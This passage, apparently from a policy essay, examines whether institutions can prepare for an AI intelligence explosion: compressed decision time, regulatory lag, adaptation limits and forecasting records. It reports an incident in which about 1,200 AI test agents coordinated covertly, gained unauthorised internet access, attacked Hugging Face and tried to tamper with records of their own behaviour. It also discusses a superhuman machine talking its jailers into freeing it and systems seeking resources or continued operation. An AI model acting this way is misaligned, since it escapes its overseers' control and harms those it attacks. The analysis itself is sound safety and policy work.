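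People need to agree beforehand on which reading will trigger which action, and who has the authority to take it. Otherwise they will argue over whether each reading is serious, and the companies in that argument know the most and have the most to lose. A low threshold will sometimes cause false alarms, and officials who have halted an industry over one will hesitate the next time. A sensible compromise might be to respond to weak evidence with minor, reversible actions, such as moving from quarterly to weekly reports, and to keep more disruptive actions for stronger evidence, although that evidence comes late.

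### Deciding under pressure

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show how a faster pace of events shortens the time for decisions. In it, everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925, and events speed up to match. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believes that war has broken out, not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

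Kennedy had six days between learning about the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing the naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if technology sped up tenfold, people would not speed up with it, so history would not simply happen sooner. The effect would be the same as slowing people down tenfold while technology advanced at its normal pace, as if everyone had lived through the last century's inventions awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

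The 31-hour crisis is a bit misleading as a forecast. Ships would still need days to cross the Atlantic, so a standoff over a blockade could still last two weeks. But the time between crises would shrink, and a government that had ten years to learn from the Cuban missile crisis would have only one year. Some crises would also be shorter, especially those in which AI systems attack computer networks without waiting for orders.

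Many institutions also run on fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one possible reason was a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could shorten a notice period like this now, before any emergency, with very little downside.

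AI could speed up some of the work. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use AI systems in policymaking and keeping emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress. An AI adviser might read ten thousand pages of evidence in minutes and draft five options within hours. The cabinet would still have to agree on one of them. It would also have to trust the adviser, which would be hard if the emergency were about whether AI systems are trustworthy.

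### A rule that takes twelve months

Suppose a rule takes 12 months from the first draft to the day it binds companies, which would be quick for legislation. For each of the three cases in the earlier growth model, the table shows how many times software quality would have doubled between the onset and the day the rule takes effect. The model is simplified and leaves out chip shortages and slow training runs, so these figures are not a forecast.

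| When work on the rule begins | When it takes effect | Doublings if r = 1.39 | Doublings if r = 1 | Doublings if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before onset | At onset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At onset | Month 12 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Six months after onset | Month 18 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| A year after onset | Month 24 | Beyond the model's limit | 5.3 | 4.2 |

With r at 1.39, a rule that takes 12 months to produce and is begun at the onset arrives when AI software is about 13 times as good as it was at the start. If drafters wait six months to begin, the software is nearly 2,000 times as good when the rule arrives. If they wait a year, the rule arrives in month 24, which the model can't describe because its equations break down at about month 19. The rule might still do some good, but they would have written it for systems that were long obsolete.

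For the rule to arrive before month 19, work on it has to start by month seven. At that point progress is still less than 60% faster than at the onset. A trigger set to go off when progress has doubled in speed does so after nine and a half months, which is too late. The tripling in speed that METR asked forecasters about in the 2025 survey doesn't happen in the model until almost month 13. If r is this high, a useful trigger for a twelve-month response has to be so sensitive that it will probably produce false alarms.

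Delay does much less harm if r is 1 or lower. A rule started a year late then takes effect two or three doublings later, when the systems it covers have improved by a factor of perhaps four to six. Legislators who assume r is this low will feel that they can wait for better evidence, but nobody currently knows r well enough to tell them whether they are right.

Drafting the rule in advance helps in all three cases. If officials need only two months to activate a finished rule, and they act at the onset, it takes effect before software quality completes half a doubling. But the number of doublings is a poor measure of danger. One doubling might enable a system to design a pathogen, and the next three might only make it cheaper to run.

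### How long responses took in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A week is short compared with a takeoff that lasts a year, but the attack was over within three days, so any measures to limit the damage had to be in place already.

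Noticing a problem can take much longer. A breach at Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's welfare benefits, happened on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. In the model with r at 1.39, twelve weeks is enough time for a little over half a doubling at the onset and almost two doublings a year later.

Laws take even longer. Illinois enacted a law requiring AI audits in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028, at least 17 months later, which is about as long as all nine doublings take in the worked example. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, most of which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

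These dates don't show how fast a frightened government could move. Legislators usually delay the start of a law to give companies and regulators time to prepare, and in an emergency they might skip that delay. The European case is still discouraging, because legislators postponed a date that was already fixed, in a year when AI companies were rapidly automating their own research.

Governments that respond faster may also respond worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* acknowledges that rapid progress could prompt governments to reform, but could also push them into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. This is a good reason to plan policy early, even if legislation has to wait.

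### When people can no longer adapt

An institution that can respond in time to one development may still fail when many arrive together. An adaptation limit is the rate or size of change beyond which people and institutions can no longer adjust in time. The idea is familiar in climate research, where *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2022) calls a limit hard when no action can prevent intolerable risks, and soft when suitable actions may exist but aren't currently available to the people who need them. Some coral reefs have reached a hard limit because nobody can cool the sea around them. A farmer who can't afford irrigation faces a soft limit.

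Most delays in a government's response are soft limits, because money, staff or a change in the law would shorten them. How fast a person can read and think is much closer to a hard limit. Some problems involve both. A government could start paying a displaced accountant within a month, but it couldn't retrain her as a nurse in that time.

If risks arrive more often, a government can suddenly reach the limit of what it can handle. Suppose a serious new risk appears once a year and takes two years to deal with. The government then has two to deal with at any time. If risks arrive ten times as often and each still takes two years, it has twenty. A ministry with enough experts for five would manage easily in the first case but fall further behind every month in the second. Sandberg (2018), writing about the risks of faster computation, suggests that there may be a "change budget" that too much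 change can deplete.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people do during those two years. They identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works, then start again. The response can come at several points. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less (remedy). None of these measures changes the AI itself, so they can work even if nobody controls who builds or uses it.

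Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between adapting after harm occurs and adapting in anticipation of it. They worry that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, especially where even a temporary failure does permanent damage. People took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Many people died because of the delay, but smoking didn't become any harder to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

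Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Trying to solve it by legislating earlier runs into a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

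An intelligence explosion would make Collingridge's dilemma worse by shortening the time between when people know too little to act well and when they can no longer act. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. This works well for something like a reporting requirement, which a government can drop after a year, but badly when the mistake is releasing a system that copies itself, because no later decision can undo that.

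### Whether slow adoption gives society time

Narayanan and Kapoor think that society has much more time than these arguments suggest. They distinguish between the methods that make AI more capable, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, most of the effects on society would come only after products were developed and adopted, which takes decades.

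Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the effect on productivity was still hard to see. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently. AI seems to be following a similar path, at least in places. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

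Safety requirements slow adoption further. Software that learned Go by playing against itself could beat any human within hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because each round of learning has to happen on real roads without killing anyone. A hospital that let an AI system prescribe drugs would face similar limits, however clever the system was.

This is a good argument against the idea that a fast takeoff would transform the whole economy within a year, but it is less reassuring about the explosion itself. The software feedback loop runs inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own products almost at once, as Anthropic's report that AI writes over 80% of its code suggests. Those companies can build the next system without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoff and leave out military uses, so they don't address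 the situation that would test their argument most.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Its case for optimism about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more than attackers do and on how much society invests in resilience. It acknowledges that resilience is difficult because it requires many agencies to work together, which decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the US government bad at doing.

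Slow adoption can even shorten the time available to defenders. A hospital that takes five years to approve new software delays AI products that might put its staff out of work, but it also delays those that would protect its network from criminals, who can start using a new model the day it comes out.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that defenders have some time to prepare, because the first system with a dangerous ability is usually expensive and under a company's control. The cost of matching it then falls quickly. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner calls the time before the ability becomes cheap an adaptation buffer, when people know what criminals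 and terrorists will soon be able to do and can get defences ready.

Toner thinks companies can make a buffer last longer by delaying the open release of dangerous abilities, and researchers can make it start earlier by getting better at forecasting particular abilities. She opposes trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands indefinitely, because a government would have to watch more people as the AI got cheaper.

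When Toner wrote, she thought that something that needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan now put the gap between the most advanced abilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If they are right, a buffer is too short for rebuilding the security of a power grid, so most of the work has to happen before the buffer begins.

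An explosion could shorten buffers further by making it easier for everyone to copy the leaders. Toner admits that she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also doesn't apply the idea of buffers to AI systems that escape human control. Such systems would be dangerous even if only responsible people had them, so there may be no buffer.

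### Why biology is harder to defend than computing

Attack and defence speed up together only in some fields. Computing is one of them, because both consist largely of writing and running software. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can often help to fix it, and a company can send out the correction within hours. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone could download the tools for free, and they strengthened defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.

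When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and defenders took some time to catch up. Many organisations still install security fixes late or never, and schools, hospitals and small public agencies often have nobody responsible for installing them. Defence can therefore lag in computing too, but mostly for reasons that money and better organisation could fix.

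In biology, the lag comes more from physical steps. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but, as Chan and colleagues observe, a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, so even infinitely fast AI could have saved only the few days of design and perhaps some weeks elsewhere. An outbreak that doubles every week grows from 100 cases to more than 100,000 in ten weeks.

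The attacker also faces physical obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan list obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment and acquiring practical laboratory skills. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order, and governments can track dangerous materials. These obstacles delay an attack, and people can strengthen each of them now, but they no longer help once a contagious virus is loose.

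This makes timing especially important in biology. A government can buy protective equipment and build a network for detecting outbreaks before it knows which disease is coming, and Toner lists both as things to do during a buffer. But a factory that can switch quickly to a new vaccine takes years to build. If work on it begins only when an AI system first shows that it can help design a dangerous virus, the factory will probably open too late for the first outbreak.

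## Whether the outcomes are too strange to foresee

A vaccine factory that opens too late fails because of timing. A plan can also fail because it prepares for the wrong thing, and a longer takeoff wouldn't fix that. The claim that an intelligence explosion would be too strange to plan for has three premises:

1. What happens after an explosion will depend on what minds beyond ours discover and choose.
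2. People can't predict what such minds will discover and choose.
3. Planning for an outcome requires predicting it.

If all three premises are true, planning is impossible whether the takeoff lasts a month or thirty years. But the argument works only if "predict" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is most plausible if predicting means knowing the details, such as which weapon someone will invent, while premise 3 is plausible only if it means knowing roughly what sort of trouble to expect.

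### Vinge's opaque wall

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the best-known version of the first premise. Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity because he thought people would then have to discard their models of the world. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

He drew an analogy with animals, which mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows because they have to try things out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such experiments much faster than we do would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

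Vinge also drew on the experience of his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do. They had once been able to place superhuman civilisations millions of years ahead, but he reported that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that it was close. This is weak evidence about planning, because a novelist needs to know what the characters want and how they talk to each other, whereas an engineer can design a sea wall with only a decent estimate of how high the water will rise.

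The essay separates weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. The first premise is much more convincing for strong superhumanity. An explosion like the one Chan and colleagues describe would begin with millions of automated researchers at about the level of human experts. People could probably understand most of these researchers' results, given time to study them. Developments would become stranger during the takeoff, so early events should be easier to foresee than later ones.

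Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because any country that banned advances in automation would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also thought that confining a superhuman machine would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers could eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. But he ended his discussion more hopefully, writing that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

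He added that the right push may not be obvious. This is a serious problem for his suggestion, because someone who has no idea where the avalanche will go has no reason to push in one place rather than another. People can influence the outcome by changing the initial conditions only if they can predict something about how those conditions affect it.

Vinge made several such predictions, even though he described an opaque wall across the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity* ends with a description of minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than people can by speech or writing. He thought our ideas of good and evil would fit such minds badly, because those ideas assume separate individuals who stay much the same. But he also thought research on fast communication between minds could help people work out what ethics would apply.

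### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper defended the second premise more rigorously in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws which let people predict its course, and Marxism was one of his main targets. In the preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

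Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. An article in Mises Wire treats the second premise as the key one, and Popper defended it by saying that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will soon invent the wheel. When his friend asks what a wheel is, the man can explain only if someone has already invented it.

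Popper extended the point to machines, arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Asking AI systems for forecasts therefore wouldn't get around the problem. They might forecast elections and epidemics better than people do, but they couldn't describe what they would discover next year without discovering it now.

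Popper wrote in the same preface that his conclusion rules out predictions of historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. It still allows many social predictions, including an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He also thought that social scientists could predict what won't happen. One of his examples was that a government can't introduce agricultural tariffs and reduce the cost of living at the same time.

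That limit is less reassuring here than in ordinary times, since an intelligence explosion consists largely of growing knowledge. But people can sometimes predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing what anyone will invent. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that a chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975. He was roughly right, although he couldn't have described most of the inventions that made it possible. In 1975 he had to lower his estimate of how fast the number would grow. Popper had warned that a trend isn't a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The growth models discussed earlier have the same weakness, since their predictions of how quickly AI will improve hold only if returns to research stay within some range.

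### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reply in his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence". He describes a beginner watching Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, play a weaker grandmaster. The beginner can't predict either player's moves, and would probably guess the same move for both in any given position, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky also imagines riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can't predict any of the turns, but he knows they will end up at the airport.

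The standard formula for chess ratings puts numbers on this. If one player is rated d points above the other, the stronger player's expected score per game (counting a draw as half a point) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The stronger player's expected score rises from about 0.76 with a gap of 200 points to 0.99 with a gap of 800. A spectator who guesses each of that player's moves correctly half the time, which would be quite good, has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing forty in a row. So the result can be almost certain even though the sequence of moves leading to it is almost completely unpredictable.

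The prediction depends on knowing what the player is trying to do. Chess players want to checkmate each other, and drivers usually go where they have agreed to go. If nobody knows what an AI system is aiming for, we can predict from its skill only that it will probably succeed. We can perhaps infer some intermediate steps, because money, computing power and remaining in operation are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. It helps us predict what a powerful system might compete for, but not what it would do after winning.

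Greater skill also doesn't guarantee a win. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen will usually lose to a strong club player. The chess argument therefore supports confident predictions only where intelligence decides the result. That is true of some tasks, such as finding flaws in software, but others, such as growing crops, take time regardless of intelligence.

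People can know in this way that a much more capable system will tend to achieve its goals, find gaps they missed, and remain subject to physical limits. This is enough to reject some plans. A company that relies on an AI system never noticing the one open port in an otherwise sealed network is like a beginner who hopes that Kasparov will overlook a mate in two. It also shows that people need to act early. A beginner can refuse the match or ask for a handicap beforehand, but can do very little after twenty moves.

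### The 1998 debate over unknowability

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) contains their comments and Vinge's replies. A two-week open discussion by email followed. Vinge wrote that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds. This group mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

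Bostrom's comment separated three ideas that people had combined under the word "singularity": very fast change, superintelligence, and unpredictability. He accepted that the first two might come true but doubted the third. He pointed out that unpredictability means knowledge of the world after the Singularity is impossible to get, not just that we have little of it. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

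Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Since people will build the first superintelligences, they should also be able to influence those systems' values, and those values would shape the world. He imagined a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to whatever state of the world best satisfies one set of values.

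The prediction about values is the most useful of these and the least reliable. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He later came to think that giving a machine the intended values is very difficult, and much of *Superintelligence* explains why. If developers can't do it reliably, knowing what they want tells us little about which track the world will take. Even a correct prediction would leave a lot unknown. We could know that a system wants as much pleasure as possible in the universe without knowing what that universe would look like.

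Hanson attacked the comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently can't think abstractly at all, not because they are some number of steps lower on a single ladder of intelligence. People can think abstractly, and they can also work in groups that understand things no individual does. So he thought the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no sharp limit. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking any further.

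This is a good argument that people could eventually understand a superhuman mind if someone explained it to them, but a weaker argument that they could predict what it will do. A club chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation of a brilliant move that the player had no chance of finding. Explanations also take time, and in a fast takeoff a newer system may need explaining before people have understood the last one.

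The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is completely unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any possibility more likely than another. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the two weren't equally likely to win. Nielsen found it ridiculous to call a world with dominant AI completely unpredictable. People could at least rule some things out. In 1982, for instance, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, and the result should hold however intelligent the device's builder is.

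In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and offered a milder claim, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still intuitively favoured the stronger version, but he had also begun to take seriously the idea of a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than ours and simply had extraordinarily good intuition. In a slow takeoff, he said, speculating about what superhumans might be like was a matter of life and death.

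The milder wording mostly satisfied Hanson. In *Singularity*, a message to the email discussion, Hanson (1998) wrote that it was hard to object to, and granted that future minds might think in radically different ways. The two sides had seemed to disagree about whether anyone can know anything, but they ended up disagreeing about how much anyone can know. The milder claim is plausible, but it doesn't support premise 2 in the form the argument needs, because premise 2 was meant to show that there can't be any plans, and "less understandable" is only a reason to expect worse ones.

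Vinge even named some signs to watch for. If engineers kept building large software systems by specifying every step, he expected progress to stall. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Neural networks, which developers train on data instead of programming step by step, took over much of AI research from about 2012. Vinge couldn't have said how they would work, but he correctly described the kind of method to watch for.

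### What a plan needs to predict

Premise 3 fails if people can plan without predicting specific events. Sometimes it is enough to predict the kinds of problem that will arise, or only which capacities will help. Hospital managers don't know who will arrive on Saturday night, but they know that some patients will have broken bones and others will be drunk, so they hire staff who can deal with both. They also keep a generator, which helps staff treat every kind of patient if the power fails.

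*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century of discoveries compressed into the decade after 1925, which is a difficult test for this distinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the major challenges and new ideas were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone who tried hard.

What could a well-informed observer have foreseen in 1925?

| Type of prediction | Example | Possible in 1925? | Use at the time |
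|---|---|---|---|
| An event | An American bomber destroys Hiroshima | No | Enormous, if anyone had believed it |
| A kind of problem | One bomb might destroy a town | Yes, vaguely | A reason for secrecy or early talks, but not enough to design inspections |
| A useful capacity | Fast reporting of disease outbreaks | Yes | Immediate, and it also helps against unknown diseases |

People did predict the second item. H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914, and in 1924 Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day blast a township. They got the details wrong or left them out. Wells's bombs, for example, went on exploding for weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, he already understood what it could lead to, and he arranged to keep his patent secret. The vague forecast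 changed what Szilard did, but it didn't prevent the bomb, and he later urged the American government to work on one.

In June 1925, governments acted on a general kind of problem before they could foresee every form of it, when they signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and bacteriological warfare. People already knew of some likely weapons, such as anthrax and plague, but nobody could have described the genetically engineered bacteria that became possible half a century later. The protocol covered those too, because it banned bacteriological warfare in general. But it banned only use, not possession, and it didn't always prevent use. Italy used gas in Ethiopia despite having ratified the protocol, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used biological weapons in China. Later negotiators still built on it, and the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s extended the ban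 to possession of biological weapons.

An example of the third item is the bureau that the League of Nations opened in Singapore in 1925 to collect reports of infectious disease from Asian ports. Its staff mostly dealt with familiar diseases such as plague and cholera, but ports could have reported a new disease by telegraph just as easily.

Hindsight makes these examples look better than they are. We remember Wells and Churchill because they turned out to be right. At about the same time, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined that the first baby grown outside the womb would be born in 1951, and a reader in 1925 had no good way to tell which of these warnings to take seriously. A vague prediction is therefore a good reason to take a measure only if the measure is inexpensive.

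MacAskill and Moorhouse think changes in ideas are even harder to predict than new technologies, and that an explosion could overturn how people understand the other challenges. Many educated people in 1925, for example, supported eugenics, and a number of American states had compulsory sterilisation laws. If supporters of eugenics had set out to prepare for a century of progress, some would have built powerful institutions to decide who could have children, and considered this farsighted. So a plan made before an explosion needs some way for later people to reverse it, particularly if it rests on moral views that its designers have never had to defend.

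### Whether uncertainty is a reason to go ahead

People can accept that the future is deeply uncertain and still disagree about what to do. In a March 2023 post on his blog *Marginal Revolution*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that we should "take the plunge" with AI. He wrote that its effects are as impossible to foresee as those of the printing press were when it was new. He considered human extinction a distant possibility, but thought the same of every other specific future. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning that end in catastrophe. In his view, destruction is easier to imagine than a working society, so people who think for a long time about an unknown future tend to become pessimistic.

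Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied three days later that Cowen had committed what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would not comfort anyone.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone is not evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either, and it doesn't give a probability. He suggested that someone with no information about a claim should think it 50% likely, but the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The chance that the aliens will kill us is 50% if the options are that they will or they won't, but 25% if the options are that they will kill us, conquer us, trade with us or ignore us. Someone with no information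 has no reason to prefer one division over the other.

Besides uncertainty, Cowen argued that China would go ahead if Americans held back, and that earlier technologies had been worth their upheavals. These are real arguments, but they are also predictions. If the history of the printing press is evidence about AI, then we can foresee something about AI's effects, and Cowen has to consider less cheerful evidence too. The chess argument suggests that a system far more capable than people would tend to get what it aims for, and developers can't yet reliably control what their systems aim for. Someone could think this evidence weaker than Cowen's history, but they can't dismiss it on the grounds that nobody can foresee the future while using history to predict it.

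The same standard applies to people who want to halt AI. They can't argue for a halt from ignorance alone, because halting also has consequences that nobody can fully foresee. Both sides need forecasts, so it matters how good past forecasts have been.

### How forecasts have turned out

The longest forecasting record comes from science fiction writers. Arb Research, a consultancy, collected predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in the mid-20th century and checked which had come true. Excluding ambiguous predictions, roughly 45% of Asimov's and of Clarke's were right, and somewhat under 40% of Heinlein's. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult each prediction was, since easy predictions raise the score. But many of the predictions were fairly specific and looked decades ahead, so getting nearly half of them right is far better than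 one would expect if the future were unforeseeable.

A forecast can be wrong about some details and still be useful for planning. In 1945 Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world using satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth. He was right about the function and the orbit, but he expected the satellites to be space stations with crews on board. Someone relying on his article could have planned well for worldwide broadcasting, but would have been wrong to start training crews.

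Recent forecasts about AI cover a much shorter period, and the errors go both ways. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the typical expert gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the typical superforecaster gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had on average given about a 25% chance to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters about 10%. In 2026 the institute concluded from newer results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

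Some forecasters closer to the AI companies made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described a takeoff within about three years. When they compared the scenario with events, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace this would take about 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until late 2027. This correction is crude because the scenario assumes that progress accelerates. Even so, a forecast that many readers had considered wild was off by about a year on this measure.

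In the spring of 2023, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in about 2026. By July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in February 2025 they expected a stronger "general AI system" in mid-2030. By July 2026, they expected it in October 2032. Their expected wait for the stronger system had therefore grown from about five and a half years to over six, after 17 months of very rapid progress.

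The questions' criteria explain this apparent oddity. The weaker question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger one includes robotics. Companies have little reason to build a system that passes exactly these tests, and AI could automate most AI research without being able to assemble a model car. A government that waited for either date could easily miss the start of a software-driven explosion.

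The errors also depend on who was forecasting and what they were forecasting. The tournament's participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly a series of developments would follow one another. Planners therefore can't apply a single correction to all forecasts, such as subtracting two years. They also can't easily tell which forecasters to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found little connection between how accurate participants were on short-term questions and how much risk they saw in the long term.

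Suppose that forecasters' median estimate puts the onset six years away, with a 10% chance that it comes within two, and that some safeguard takes three years to build. If the forecast is well calibrated, starting today leaves a little more than a 10% chance that the onset comes before the safeguard is ready. Waiting three years to start, so that the safeguard is ready on the median date, raises that chance to 50%.

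The two kinds of error usually have different consequences. If the onset comes later than expected, the government pays to maintain a safeguard that nobody needs yet. If it comes earlier, a half-built safeguard may be useless. This is a reason to start early on anything that is slow to build and cheap to maintain, but not a reason to announce a date. If a minister tells the public that everything will change in 2027 and that year turns out to be fairly normal, she will find it harder to get money for the same safeguard in 2028, when she may need it more.

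## Whether knowing what is coming makes people ready

Even an accurate forecast of a possible intelligence explosion helps only if someone acts on it. To be ready, people have to learn of the prospect, believe it, know what to do about it, do it, and keep doing it once it becomes expensive or unpopular. People who want wider awareness often assume that the later steps will follow from the first.

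Suppose that 90% of the officials who matter have heard that a rapid intelligence explosion is possible, and 60% of those believe it. Half of the believers know of a useful measure, 40% of those carry it out, and half of those stick with it. About 5% of the officials are then prepared. Informing the remaining 10% would raise this to 6%, while doubling the share who act on what they know would raise it to nearly 11%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why another warning may do little for people who have already heard several.

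Some of the best-informed people in AI have described a gap between knowing what is coming and being ready for it. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. When he left in 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him later clarifying that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company disbanded his AGI readiness team and moved its work to other teams.

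### Toffler's case for anticipation

The American writer Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that "too much change in too short a time" causes stress and disorientation, but that people can learn to cope with it. He wanted schools to teach children about possible futures as well as the past, and citizens to meet in assemblies to discuss where technology should go. He also advised people to keep some parts of their lives stable while others changed.

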